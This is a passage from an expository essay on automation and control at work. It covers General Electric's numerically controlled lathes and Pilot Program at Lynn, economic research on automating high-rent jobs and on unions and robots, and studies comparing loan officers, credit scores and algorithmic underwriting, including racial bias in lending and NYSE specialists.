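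In December 1963 the operators complained formally that they had to stop the tape to measure parts, adjust for tool wear and catch programming errors, and that new programs went wrong more than nine times in ten. GE replied that the tape made the work easier. Its supervisors evidently doubted this, because they were quietly paying some operators the higher rate in return for more output. When the others found out in October 1964, they began a walkout that lasted a week and grew to about six hundred people.

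GE reviewed the grade and confirmed it. On 22 January 1965 the whole plant went on strike, the first time in the local union's history that it had done so over a pay grade. The strike lasted twenty-eight days and ended with the operators getting R-19.

During the dispute GE had offered to pay the higher grade if the union would limit "bumping", the right of long-serving workers to take the jobs of newer ones during layoffs. So saving money on wages was not GE's only concern. The company said it could not afford to train people who kept leaving, which was reasonable because turnover on these machines was high. Noble suspects that it also wanted to keep out experienced union members, who had started the dispute over the grade after using bumping to enter the department. The union agreed to negotiate about transfers, but its members voted down the proposed changes.

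A researcher for the union had meanwhile looked at what other factories paid. He found that operators of the new machines earned as much as those on the old ones in some factories and less in others, depending mainly on how strong the local union was and how well it negotiated. If the work needed as much skill as before, GE's lower pay grade would have raised profit by moving money from the operators to the company, with no gain in efficiency.

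### Tape time

Managers at Lynn judged the machines by "tape time", the share of working time when the tape was running the machine, and aimed for 80 per cent. The machines were expensive and soon became obsolete, so the company had good reason to keep them busy. But tape time was a poor measure of useful work, because it included time spent cutting scrap and fell when an operator stopped the tape to correct a tool that was about to ruin a part.

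The measure was also easy to cheat. Operators could stretch a twenty-minute finishing job to an hour and a half by running a tape meant for rough cutting, and GE's time-study men apparently did not notice. Each machine also had dials for overriding the programmed speed and feed. Operators needed these to make good parts, but could also use them to slow the work down. An engineer at Lynn drew up a plan to lock the dials, but management never carried it out because the quality of the parts would have suffered.

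Supervisors put more pressure on the operators, who stopped using their initiative. "If you treat us like button-pushers, we'll work like button-pushers," some operators said. They no longer cleaned the tape readers or helped to find faults, and sometimes they let a machine crash. By 1968 the building with the most advanced equipment had the plant's highest scrap rate, highest staff turnover and lowest productivity. GE had fifty-two of these machines at Lynn, worth over $5 million, and planned to double the number. Like the owners of Roberts's mules, it had bought machines that were supposed to need less skill and found that they still depended on the people who ran them.

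### The Pilot Program

A team of managers studied the problem in 1968 and concluded that the main cause was how GE had designed the jobs. That autumn they started the Pilot Program with seven lathes, twenty-one volunteers and a leader for each of the three shifts, but no foreman. The operators, called pilots, received a 10 per cent bonus, chose their own lunch breaks, and overlapped with the next shift by eighteen minutes to pass on information. They began to help correct tapes, repair fixtures, inspect parts and plan the work.

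Another reason for GE to offer something attractive was that it was about to abolish piecework for some 120 people upstairs, who had learned to beat the system and earned well as a result. The company said it wanted a payment scheme "that we can control". Internal papers show that managers planned to present the two changes together. The union accepted the program largely for the bonus and hoped to spread it to the rest of the plant.

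During the first year and a half, some managers said output and quality had risen, while others said nothing had improved. A national strike that began in the autumn of 1969 stopped the program for 101 days. Supervisors ran the machines during the strike and left behind a quarter of a million dollars' worth of parts that needed reworking. In June 1970 GE let the pilots take over scheduling, paperwork and decisions about whether to accept parts from other departments. The pilots refused to take over discipline. *Forces of Production* reports that output and machine use rose at once and that losses fell, but gives no figures.

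The few figures that exist conflict. Austin De Groat, who managed and supported the program, calculated a net saving of $190,000 for 1970. In 1971 GE extended the program to all sixty or so operators of numerically controlled lathes in the area, with a 16 per cent bonus for the original pilots. A General Motors executive who visited in June 1972 reported less scrap, no grievances and no more bottleneck, but also rising absenteeism. He wrote that managers couldn't prove a saving because they had not recorded a baseline and the products had since changed. A month later GE told the union that it saw no significant fall in labour cost and no improvement in quality or in machine use, which it still measured by tape time.

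In March 1974 a manager put the program's cost at $800,000 a year, or more than $13,000 for each of the sixty operators. The 16 per cent bonuses could account for all of that only if basic pay exceeded $80,000 a year, an absurd figure for machinists in 1974. The manager must have counted something else, perhaps lost output. Noble believed that the program paid for itself, but we can't tell from these figures whether it did.

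GE announced that month that it would end the program, then agreed to continue it on a trial basis under new terms. Foremen, fixed lunch breaks and time clocks returned, and relations quickly broke down. A manager once ordered the operators to stop their machines and sweep the floor, then forgot to tell them to stop sweeping, so they swept all day. The company gave final notice in February 1975, and the program formally ended that April.

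Noble concludes that GE knowingly gave up profitable production to keep its authority. GE's headquarters was certainly worried about authority. In a May 1971 memo, Don Sorenson, who managed employee relations there, asked what it would mean to delegate "management responsibilities to hourly employees, especially in a unionized plant". He also asked whether GE was paying too much. That worry became more serious in August 1972, when turret and engine lathe operators nearby petitioned to be included and union branches at GE plants in several other states were becoming interested. GE could afford the bonus for sixty people, but might not have been able to afford it for thousands.

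The terms of the 1974 trial are better evidence of motive than the memo. GE kept paying the bonuses but took away the pilots' freedom to run their own area. When it ended the program a year later, it took until 1979 to phase out the bonuses. If money had been the main problem, GE would probably have cut the bonuses and left the pilots their freedom, especially as some pilots later said they would have given up the bonus to keep the foremen out. GE may have kept paying because it feared a strike, but it was clearly in more of a hurry to restore supervision than to save on wages. Noble reports that output and quality then fell again, though angry workers may have been partly responsible.

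General Foods ran a scheme similar to Lynn's at a pet-food factory in Topeka, Kansas, where unit costs fell by 5 per cent and the company saved about $1 million a year. *Business Week* reported that the scheme ran into trouble because managers, lawyers and engineers felt threatened by workers who were doing parts of their jobs. The savings at Topeka are better documented than those at Lynn, and they make Noble's reading of Lynn more plausible. The case also suggests that management was not united. Supervisors and specialists often had the most to lose, and they might defend their own positions whatever the effect on the company.

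### Small shops and other critics

In December 1984 The New York Review of Books printed an objection from B. Kuttner, who ran Computer Tool and Die Systems. Kuttner argued that Noble had looked at the wrong part of the industry. A trade association estimated that about 90 per cent of numerically controlled machines were in job shops, which make small orders for other firms. Most of these shops had fewer than fifty employees. They bought the machines because programming suited batches of roughly 50 to 2,000 parts, too many to make by hand and too few to justify a special machine. Kuttner had never seen the switch to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge, and thought that machinists gained skill because they now planned the cutting as well as doing it. He accepted that aerospace companies had separated programming from machining.

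The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed the book favourably, replied with figures from a 1983 survey by the magazine *American Machinist*. Plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 per cent of all machine tools and 60 per cent of the numerically controlled ones. Kuttner's 90 per cent was far too high if he meant small firms, though large factories can contain job shops too. But smaller plants' share of numerically controlled machines had risen from 22 per cent in 1973, according to *Forces of Production*, to about 40 per cent in the 1983 survey, in line with their share of all machine tools. Fallows thought Kuttner's description might become more typical as prices fell and the machines spread.

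Noble's own book helps explain why small shops eventually adopted numerical control. In the 1960s manufacturers began to sell simpler machines that moved the tool to a set position and drilled or cut there, which was enough for most ordinary parts. These machines sold about ten times as many units as the complex type, without the support of an Air Force program. A small shop also had no planning office to move decisions to. Its owner used numerical control mainly to position holes accurately, so efficiency is the obvious motive.

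Kuttner bases his claim that machinists stayed in charge on his own experience, which conflicts with what Noble heard in larger plants. Noble asked two managers at a Connecticut factory why operators didn't write their own programs, since much of the work was simple. The managers first said that operators couldn't set speeds and feeds, then that they couldn't understand the language. Noble pointed out that operators already set speeds and feeds and could be seen reading the tapes. One of the managers finally admitted that they didn't want operators to program.

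In 1978 Noble visited a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, that was about the size of General Electric's plant at Lynn and had similar computer-controlled machines. Operators there learned programming, changed programs as they saw fit, and sent the corrected tape to a programmer for approval. One programmer said he didn't mind, because the operator "knows best". At Lynn only supervisors and programmers could edit a program, and the controls were often locked. Noble gives no output figures for Kongsberg, and he admits that the factory was unusual even in Norway because its union was so strong. But the example shows that the machines did not determine who made the decisions.

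Historians disagreed about the book. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, reports that most academic reviewers admired it and that Carroll Pursell predicted it would become a classic. Merritt Roe Smith praised the research but thought Noble was careless about chronology and too ready to dismiss economic explanations. The harshest review came from David Brody, a labour historian who shared Noble's interest in workers' control. He found the book dogmatic and complained of a gap between what the military envisaged and what corporations did. That gap is visible in the aircraft companies, which had to be paid to take the machines, and at Lynn, where managers first tried to do without their operators' judgement, then asked for it, and finally put the foremen back.

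## Automation aimed at well-paid jobs: evidence from the US economy, 1980 to 2016

McCormick's foundry and General Electric's lathes are single cases, so they can't show how often employers automate a job because of what it pays. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2025) tried to measure this for the whole United States between 1980 and 2016 in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*. They estimate that the jobs firms automated had paid about 35 per cent more than the same workers could earn elsewhere, and that the loss of this extra pay offset most of the productivity gain from automation. The paper appeared in the May 2026 print issue of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (Dizikes 2026, MIT News).

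### How a firm can gain when society loses

Suppose a factory worker earns 30 but would produce and earn 20 in the next best job. The extra 10 is rent. A machine that does the same task costs 25. If the firm buys it, the firm gains 5 and the worker loses 10, so society is 5 worse off.

Counting resources gives the same answer. The factory's output is unchanged, while society spends 25 on the machine and gets 20 from the worker's new job, a loss of 5. The wage of 30 overstated the cost to society of employing the worker, because 10 of it was only a transfer from the firm. As Acemoglu told Dizikes, "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity." A machine costing 15 would still take 10 from the worker, but it would save the firm 15 and leave society 5 better off. Profit conflicts with efficiency only when the machine costs between 20 and 30.

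The waste depends on something that stops the wage from falling, such as a national union contract or licensing rules. Otherwise the worker would accept 24 rather than go elsewhere for 20, and at 24 the firm would have no reason to buy the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat rents as fixed, and argue that their conclusion still holds if wages adjust only partly. It fails if firms and workers bargain efficiently over pay and the number of jobs together, since they would then agree on a wage of 24.

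A firm may also pay a rent on purpose, to make people work. Suppose a worker who neglects the job can earn 10 on the side, but has an even chance of getting caught and having to take another job that pays 20 instead. At a wage of 30, neglect brings in either 40 or 20, an average of 30, so the worker gains nothing by it. At a wage of 24, neglect would average 27, and the worker would be better off slacking. The firm therefore can't cut the wage below 30 without making neglect worthwhile, even if the worker offers to accept less.

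This rent serves a purpose, but a rent that workers win by threatening to leave may not. Acemoglu and Restrepo model both kinds and get the same result. In each case, the firm pays the worker more than the worker could produce elsewhere, and it may buy a machine that wastes resources to avoid paying that wage.

The automation in this example is wasteful only if the extra pay is a rent. If the worker gets the extra 10 for putting up with heat and danger, losing the job costs 10 in pay but also ends a hardship worth 10. The firm still gains 5, and in this case society does too. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore have to separate rents from pay for unpleasant work before they can call any automation wasteful.

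### Why firms automate high-rent tasks first

In their model the economy produces goods by combining many tasks. A firm can give a task to workers from any of several groups or, if somebody has invented a suitable machine, to the machine. Each group has a base wage, *w*, which its members earn in jobs that pay no rent. A task may pay a multiple of that wage, *μ*, which is 1.5 for the worker who earns 30 instead of 20. If a worker produces *ψ* units of the task and the machine's cost per unit is *c*, automation is profitable but wasteful when

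*w* × *μ* / *ψ* > *c* > *w* × *μ̄* / *ψ*

where *μ̄* is the average multiple that the group earns in the tasks it still does. On the left is what the firm pays for a unit of the task, and on the right is what the same labour is worth elsewhere. With one unit per worker and no rents in other jobs, the example gives 30 > 25 > 20.

Acemoglu and Restrepo then suppose that inventors are as likely to develop machines for low-rent tasks as for high-rent ones. Firms still automate high-rent tasks more often, even if they have nothing against well-paid workers. If a machine costing 25 can do either of two tasks, and workers are paid 30 for one and 22 for the other, the firm saves money only by automating the first.

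The model also has a testable consequence for pay within a group of similar workers. Those at the bottom have no rent to lose, so their pay falls only because displaced colleagues compete for the same jobs. Workers higher up lose their rents as well. At the very top, some people keep well-paid tasks that no machine can do. A graph of pay changes from the lowest earners to the highest should therefore be U-shaped, with the deepest losses among people who earn well for their group but are not at its very top. Economists had more often expected technology to widen pay gaps within groups as well as between them.

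### Measuring automation and rents

The study divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race or ethnicity, and whether they were born in the United States. It compared each group's pay in the 1980 census with its pay in surveys from 2015 to 2017.

No official source records which tasks firms automated, so the paper estimates this. For each of 49 industries, it calculates how much of the fall in labour's share of income was associated with the spread of robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery. It assigns that part of the fall to routine jobs, defined as the third of occupations with the most routine content, and then to the groups that held those jobs in 1980. By this measure, groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15 to 20 per cent of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few. The method assumes that firms automated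 only routine work and that, within an industry, they automated every group's routine work at the same rate.

Pay changes within groups followed the predicted U-shape. For every 10 percentage points of tasks that a group lost to automation, pay fell by about 16 per cent among its lower earners, by 25 to 30 per cent between its 70th and 90th percentiles, and by about 16 per cent again at the 99th. If the additional loss in the upper part was lost rent, the automated jobs had paid 37 per cent more than the workers' alternatives. Adjusting for job quality, using a 1977 survey of working conditions, reduces that figure to 28 per cent.

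The paper also checks whether the exposed groups had moved out of high-rent jobs, using four signs of rent. The estimated rent in the automated jobs was 39 per cent based on pay differences between industries and occupations for similar workers, 20 per cent based on the pay cuts people took after losing a job, 28 per cent based on how rarely people left for another employer, and 45 per cent based on how rarely they quit into unemployment. The two quitting figures are the most persuasive, because a rent gives workers a reason to stay in a job, while extra pay that only makes up for miserable work does not. The paper settles on 35 per cent based on all four estimates.

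Such different measures agree, so the finding is unlikely to be a quirk of one survey. But the study compares groups of workers and does not follow the decisions of individual firms. Imports and offshoring also destroyed well-paid factory jobs in these years. The estimates control for each group's share of manufacturing jobs and for the growth or decline of its industries, which probably removes much, but not all, of the influence of imports and offshoring on the results.

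### Inequality and productivity

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation accounts for 52 per cent of the rise in wage inequality between groups. Of this, 42 percentage points come from lower demand for the exposed groups' work and 10 points from lost rents. The rents matter most for men without a college degree, whose real wages fell by 6.5 per cent. In the model, automation lowers these men's wages by 8 per cent when lost rents are included, but by only 2.4 per cent when they are left out.

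In a simple example, a worker is paid 135 but could earn only 100 elsewhere, and the extra 35 is called a rent. Under the paper's assumption that automation cuts the cost of a task by 30 per cent, replacing this worker saves the firm about 40. The worker loses the 35, so society gains only about 5. In the full model, cost savings raised productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) by 3 per cent between 1980 and 2016, but lost rents reduced it by 2.7 per cent, leaving a net gain of 0.3 per cent.

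This offset of 90 per cent is the top of the published range of 60 to 90 per cent. The 60 per cent figure assumes that the automated jobs paid a rent of 20 per cent instead of 35. With a rent of 50 per cent, automation would have reduced productivity.

The range leaves out uncertainty about the cost saving, which matters just as much. The 30 per cent figure comes from research on industrial robots and was applied to every kind of automation for lack of better data. If machines halved the cost of a task, the firm in the example would save about 67, and the worker's loss of 35 would offset only about half of that. If they cut the cost by 20 per cent, the firm would save 27, less than the worker's loss, and society would be worse off. It is fairly safe to conclude that lost rents used up a substantial part of the gains, but much less safe to say that they used up nearly all of them.

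Acemoglu and Restrepo write that a desire to eliminate rents partly drives automation, and they find more automation in industries with higher rents. This fits the bargaining motive better than simple efficiency, but managers may have only compared the cost of labor with the cost of automation, without considering workers' bargaining power.

The study provides no direct evidence that firms wanted control, and pay data could hardly provide any. Where rents exist to motivate effort, they are largest in jobs that are hard to supervise. If the chance of catching the neglectful worker fell from a half to a third, the firm would have to pay 40 instead of 30. A machinist who sets his own pace may therefore be both the most expensive person to employ and the hardest to control, and a firm that replaces him solves both problems.

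The study also did not examine oversight. It measured jobs and wages, so it treats an inspector who could stop a production line the same as anyone else on the same pay. It found some signs that the loss of rents was larger early in the period, perhaps because firms had automated the highest-rent jobs first. The data end in 2016, before generative AI, which can do many tasks that robots and older software could not and may expose well-paid jobs that earlier automation did not affect.

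### Choosing technology to bargain better

The firms in this model take wages as given and get rid of expensive jobs. In an earlier model by Lars Stole and Jeffrey Zwiebel, firms choose technology partly to hold down the pay of the people they keep. Stole and Zwiebel set out the mathematics in a 1993 working paper, *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts*, and published the model in 1996 as *Organizational Design and Technology Choice under Intrafirm Bargaining*.

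In the model, employees can quit or reopen pay talks at any time before production starts, and the firm can't train a replacement in time. The firm and each employee evenly split the gain from the employee staying. Pay therefore depends on how much the firm would lose if the employee quit.

In one of their examples, one employee produces 6, two together produce 7, and each could earn 2 elsewhere. A firm with one employee pays a wage of 4 and keeps 2. If it hires a second, each employee earns 2⅓ and the firm also keeps 2⅓. The hiring is wasteful, since the second employee adds only 1 to output and could have earned 2 elsewhere. The firm still profits from it because the first employee can no longer threaten to halt all production. Bargaining can thus lead a firm to employ too many people, the opposite of the result in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

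The same reasoning applies to machines. Stole and Zwiebel prove that, for a given number of employees, such a firm buys too much equipment that replaces labour. It buys too little equipment that makes each additional employee more valuable, because employees could then ask for more pay.

A firm may even choose a method that produces less. Suppose two employees have no other job to go to, and together produce 6. The firm keeps 3⅓ if either could produce 4 alone, but only 2⅔ if either could produce just 2 alone, because a resignation would then reduce output by 4 instead of 2. By the same formula, a firm would keep 3 from a method that yields 4 with one employee and only 5 with two. It would prefer this method to the one that yields 6 with two employees but only 2 with one. Lancashire's mill owners had a similar problem with their hand-mule spinners.

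This is a more direct account of the bargaining motive, since the firm chooses the technology for its effect on pay negotiations. But it is theory, and it applies best to small firms or to employees who are hard to replace, such as managers and key engineers. Under this theory, some firms also have a reason to welcome a union. If the two indispensable employees bargained together, the firm would keep 3 instead of 2⅔, because it would no longer face two separate threats to stop most of the work.

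### Do unions and strikes bring more robots?

The clearest evidence that higher pay leads firms to adopt robots comes from minimum wages. *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared similar American manufacturers on either side of state borders, using data from 1992 to 2021. A 10 per cent higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by roughly 8 per cent of its average level. A legal minimum raises pay without making the work more skilled or unpleasant, so this supports the idea that firms automate in response to the wage itself. However, this evidence concerns the lowest-paid workers, not those with the largest rents.

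Unions are harder to study because countries with strong unions differ from others in many ways. Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, found more robots where union membership was high and the law protected labour rights. The link was strongest in industries such as car making, where a firm can't recover much of its investment if production stops. A press that stamps car bodies is little use to other firms, so workers who threaten to walk out can demand more. Countries with strong labour protections also invested less in equipment that needs workers to run it. These findings match Stole and Zwiebel's predictions about the two kinds of equipment.

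Presidente cautions that his country and industry data can't establish cause. Japan fits the theory poorly. Its car industry had about 100 robots for every thousand employees, as many as France's, although union agreements covered well under 20 per cent of Japanese workers and nearly all French ones.

Evidence from individual workplaces points towards cooperation. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2020), in *Robots and Worker Voice*, used a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. Workplaces with a union, works council or similar body were more likely to use robots and AI data-analysis software. Past strikes did not explain the link, which came mainly from places with centralized pay-setting, where local representatives have little influence over wages. Belloc, Burdin and Landini suggest that representatives helped with training, job redesign and working hours, which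 made staff less hostile to the machines. They present this as exploratory, but it seriously challenges the view that every link between unions and robots reflects an employer's counter-attack.

Robots can also weaken unions. Balcázar (2022), in *Unions and robots*, found that robots reduced union membership in the United States between 2004 and 2014. He argues that robots made skilled workers more productive, so they gave up more when they spent time on union activity. A factory with many robots and a weak union may therefore have had a strong union when it bought the robots, and the employer may not have planned the union's decline.

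The effect of strikes on automation seems to depend on the country. *The robots strike back?* (2026), a study of 14 European countries between 1992 and 2017, found no conclusive evidence that strikes by themselves led to more robots. Strikes were associated with more automation where labour relations were liberal, with few rules to constrain employers, but with slower automation where they were more regulated and cooperative. Powerful unions can limit the use of machines directly, as American dockworkers have done in their contracts. Unions in early nineteenth-century England, where strikes and patents rose together, had little power to do this.

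## Finance: loan officers and stock exchange floor traders

Pay records show what an automated job was worth to the worker, but not whether the worker made good decisions. In finance, researchers can also measure the quality of those decisions, because borrowers eventually repay or default and exchanges record the price of every trade. Economists can therefore compare results with and without the loan officer or floor trader. They have found that some of these workers used their positions to help themselves and some knew things the software did not, and that these groups partly overlapped on the New York Stock Exchange.

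### What a credit score replaces

BancaMia, a Colombian bank, lends to very small businesses, which rarely have audited accounts. Its loan officers therefore visit applicants and collect the figures themselves. To estimate a restaurant's sales, an officer might count the tables served at lunchtime and multiply by the average price of a meal. Economists call this soft information because only the person who collected it can easily check it.

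A credit score is a formula's estimate of how likely a borrower is to default. Statisticians look at past loans, find which facts about the borrowers were associated with late payment, and give each fact a weight. BancaMia's consultants used the applicant's years in business and record of late payments, along with the loan officer's impressions of how organized the business was and how stable its income seemed. The score therefore used only information the officer already had. A bank can show such a score to the people who decide, or set a cut-off and let software approve everyone who meets it.

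Head offices have good reasons to distrust an officer's judgement. Lenders commonly pay officers a bonus for making loans, and an officer may have spent the bonus by the time the borrower defaults. BancaMia tried to discourage bad lending by basing bonuses on repayment as well as on the number and size of loans. Officers may also exaggerate the prospects of friends and relatives, or turn people away because of their race. When head office can't check the sales figure, it can't tell whether a loan was a favour or a shrewd decision. Head offices also have a legitimate reason to want uniform decisions, since similar businesses can fairly expect the same answer.

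A score does not remove these problems if the officer still enters the data. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) cites a study of a lender that decided by score alone and paid officers a bonus for each loan. The officers no longer made the lending decision, but they distorted the information they entered.

### Scores in Colombian credit committees

Paravisini and Schoar tested BancaMia's score in a randomized trial. A committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists considered each application. When the members could not decide, they sent the officer back for more information or referred the case to a regional manager, whose basic salary was four to eight times a loan officer's.

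The trial ran for four months in eight branches and covered 1,421 applications. After the officer had collected the information for an application, a research assistant sitting in on the committee's meetings randomly assigned the application to one of three procedures. The committee either decided without a score, saw the score before it began, or made a provisional decision knowing it would see the score immediately afterwards.

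Without a score, committees failed to decide 11 per cent of loan applications. Scores cut this by 4.6 percentage points, or about two-fifths. Committees with scores also spent about 46 seconds longer on each application than the usual four minutes and forty seconds, and most of the extra time went on difficult cases.

When committees had to make a provisional decision before seeing the score, that decision already showed three-quarters of the improvement, and they almost never changed it afterwards. Most of the benefit therefore can't have come from information in the score. Members made better use of what they already knew when they expected a score to appear beside their decision.

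Paravisini and Schoar could not establish why, since nobody's pay depended on the score. Members may have wanted to look competent. They may also have been more willing to decide hard cases when they could cite the score if a loan went bad, which would be a mild form of blame shifting.

Defaults in the trial branches fell by 1.2 percentage points compared with similar branches, from a base of about 9.5 per cent, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. The number of loans did not change, but the committees made decisions that would otherwise have gone to regional managers or to a second meeting. This was part of the plan, since the bank's managers had said they wanted to decentralize approval as well as save labour. Junior staff at BancaMia therefore gained authority, whereas Braverman's thesis would suggest that a head office uses a score to take decisions away from them. The committees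 remained in charge throughout, so the results do not apply to a bank that lets the score decide.

### Software against human underwriters

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a more drastic change, in which an algorithm did the underwriter's whole job. An American car lender randomly assigned 140,000 loan applications either to the algorithm or to human underwriters, who decide whether to lend and on what terms. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit and defaulted 6.8 per cent less often than the underwriters'.

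The algorithm's loans also carried higher interest rates, so some of the extra profit probably came from charging borrowers more rather than from greater efficiency. The fall in defaults is better evidence of efficiency, because a default usually means that the lender loses money and the borrower loses the car.

The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but that underwriters did much worse as loans became riskier and more complex. Underwriters also fell further behind near cut-offs where their interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. In conference comments on the study, also titled *Rise of the Machines*, Indarte (2021) asked whether the software did better because of incentives or because it processed information better, and how far the result would apply to other lenders. The first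 question matters because a lender could fix bad incentives by changing how it pays its underwriters, without replacing them.

### Giving discretion back

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran the opposite experiment and gave people more discretion over a machine's decision. The 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later, and all used Credit2B, a service whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. In December 2018, a random half of the lenders got an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. The others still saw only the machine's figure, although some could depart from it with a manager's approval.

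The lenders with the slider did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, which suggests that they used it mainly to lend more to customers they thought the model had underrated. Some had information that a database was unlikely to contain. For example, one customer was grateful for a supplier's generous initial terms and had promised, "Rest assured, we will eventually pay you guys".

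Over the next two months, late payment fell 13 per cent more among the lenders with the slider than among the others. Nearly all the benefit came from private companies with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. For public companies and other private ones, the model alone did just as well. Discretion made repayment worse when several lenders were competing for the same customer. Costello and colleagues think the lenders may have accepted more risk to win sales, because orders grew 68 per cent more in the group with the slider. That figure is hard to take at face value, since it covers only two months and total credit had not changed. It also isn't broken down by customer.

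The study has other weaknesses. Credit2B did not record who moved the slider, so the researchers had to infer its use from the amounts lent. They did not register their subgroups in advance, which makes a chance finding more likely. One of the researchers also sat on an advisory board at Credit2B. But random assignment makes the overall result fairly credible, and the subgroup result is plausible because a model has the least data on companies with little public information.

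At a lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, loan officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model decided alone from 2021 until the middle of 2023, according to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation about the company. The lender then brought the officers back to decide with the model's recommendations in front of them. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that the officers added more profit when loans depended on soft information, and less when the officers had conflicts of interest.

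### Race and mortgage decisions

US law has banned racial discrimination in mortgage lending since 1968, so prejudice among underwriters would be a strong reason to remove their discretion. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) looked for such prejudice in nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019 in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* Lenders refused 18 per cent of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants.

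All of these applications had gone through underwriting software run by government-backed agencies, and the software is not allowed to consider race or neighbourhood. It only makes a recommendation, and an underwriter at the lender decides, so the researchers could compare the recommendations with the decisions. The gap between Black and white applicants was about 9 percentage points. It would have been about the same if lenders had followed the software, because Black applicants had lower credit scores and larger debts on average.

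When the researchers compared applicants with the same recommendation, credit score, debts and other recorded details, the gap shrank to 2 points, with gaps of 1.4 points for Asian applicants and 1 point for Hispanic ones. A well-known study of the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Underwriters were still more likely to overrule the software to refuse minority applicants and to accept white ones.

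Even the remaining 2-point gap may overstate prejudice. The data left out some risks, such as low savings. The gap was also largest at lenders that were strict with white applicants too, and close to zero at the most lenient lenders. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that unequal treatment now explains little of the difference in refusals. They did not examine whether the lenders' criteria were fair, and they found signs that minority borrowers received worse service.

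An earlier study by Robert Bartlett and others attributed far more discrimination to loan officers. According to NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, it estimated that between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applicants were refused loans from 2009 to 2015 because of officers' discrimination, and it found no difference in refusals by algorithmic lenders. Bhutta and colleagues object that Bartlett's published estimates did not allow for credit scores. Their newer study is more convincing on this point, since a lender would consider an applicant's score. It suggests that automating the last step would remove a little unfairness but leave most of the gap.

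Not all software is blind to race. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) describes an experiment at Lehigh University in which commercial language models assessed loan applications. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. An agency can leave race out of the inputs to a conventional scoring formula, but a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about race.

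### When discretion is worth keeping

Removing discretion helps most when the lender already has the important facts as data and the officer can gain from a bad decision, as seems to have been the case at the car lender. Discretion is more valuable when the borrower has few records and the person deciding has dealt with the borrower directly and does not profit from lending too much. In intermediate cases, a lender can keep the officer and make the officer's judgement easier to check, which is roughly what BancaMia did.

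Officers who work with a model also need encouragement to disagree with it. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when urged to question the AI's recommendations. If officers accept the recommendations automatically, a lender may pay for human judgement and get only the model's answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

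Regulators have been reluctant to let lenders blame the software. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the Massachusetts attorney general's allegations that it had failed to check its AI underwriting for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. That November, Singapore's financial regulator proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover both models that only produce a score and AI agents that carry out several steps by themselves. An agent that gathers an applicant's documents, assesses them and sends the refusal could take over the fact-collecting that BancaMia's score left to the loan officer. The lending experiments did not test such agents.

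### Specialists and floor brokers

For most of the twentieth century, people trading shares on the New York Stock Exchange depended on two kinds of intermediary. A floor broker carried a client's order across the trading floor and bargained in person. The broker might reveal a large order only in parts, to keep the price from moving against the client. A specialist stood at a fixed post and ran the market in particular shares. Specialists kept the book of waiting orders, matched buyers with sellers, and had a duty to trade with their own money when nobody else would.

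The specialist's post was profitable. Suppose one customer will sell at $20.00 and another will pay $20.10. A specialist who buys from the first and sells to the second makes ten cents a share. If the buyer has not yet arrived, this is fair payment for taking a risk, but if both orders are already in the book, the customers could have traded with each other without the specialist. Specialists could also see which orders were waiting and trade ahead of them. In 2004 five specialist firms agreed to pay more than $240 million to settle charges of this kind brought by the exchange and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator.

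Preventing this was a serious reason to automate. A computer that matches orders by price and time of arrival does not trade for its own profit, and it applies the same rules to a pension fund's order as to any other. But privileged positions survived in another form. In *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes how high-speed trading firms pay to place their machines close to the exchange's computers so they can react to new prices a tiny fraction of a second before others.

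### Why members resisted, and how they lost control

Members of an exchange were in a far stronger position than McCormick's moulders because they owned the place where they worked. Until the 2000s the New York exchange belonged to its members, and trading on the floor required a membership, or "seat". If anyone could trade through a screen, a seat would lose much of its value. Part of the members' income was a rent from this restricted access, and they could vote to protect it.

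MacKenzie describes a similar history in Chicago, where futures traders shouted and signalled to each other in pits. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange started its electronic system, Globex, in 1992, but at first ran it only while the pits were closed. Members also had a reasonable argument for floor trading, since traders who can see and hear one another may learn who is desperate to sell. In *Automated Versus Floor Trading* (2001), Kumar Venkataraman compared similar shares and found that trading on the automated Paris exchange cost more than trading in New York, by 0.14 per cent of the value traded.

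Competition weakened the members' position. In 1997 and 1998, trading in German government bond futures moved from the pits of a London exchange to a cheaper electronic exchange in Frankfurt. The members' position weakened further when exchanges became shareholder-owned companies. The Chicago exchange converted in 2000, and the New York exchange did so in 2006 when it merged with Archipelago, an electronic rival. Floor traders who owned seats had wanted business to pass through the floor, but shareholders earn from fees on every trade, however it arrives. Former members who received shares therefore had less reason to object to electronic trading.

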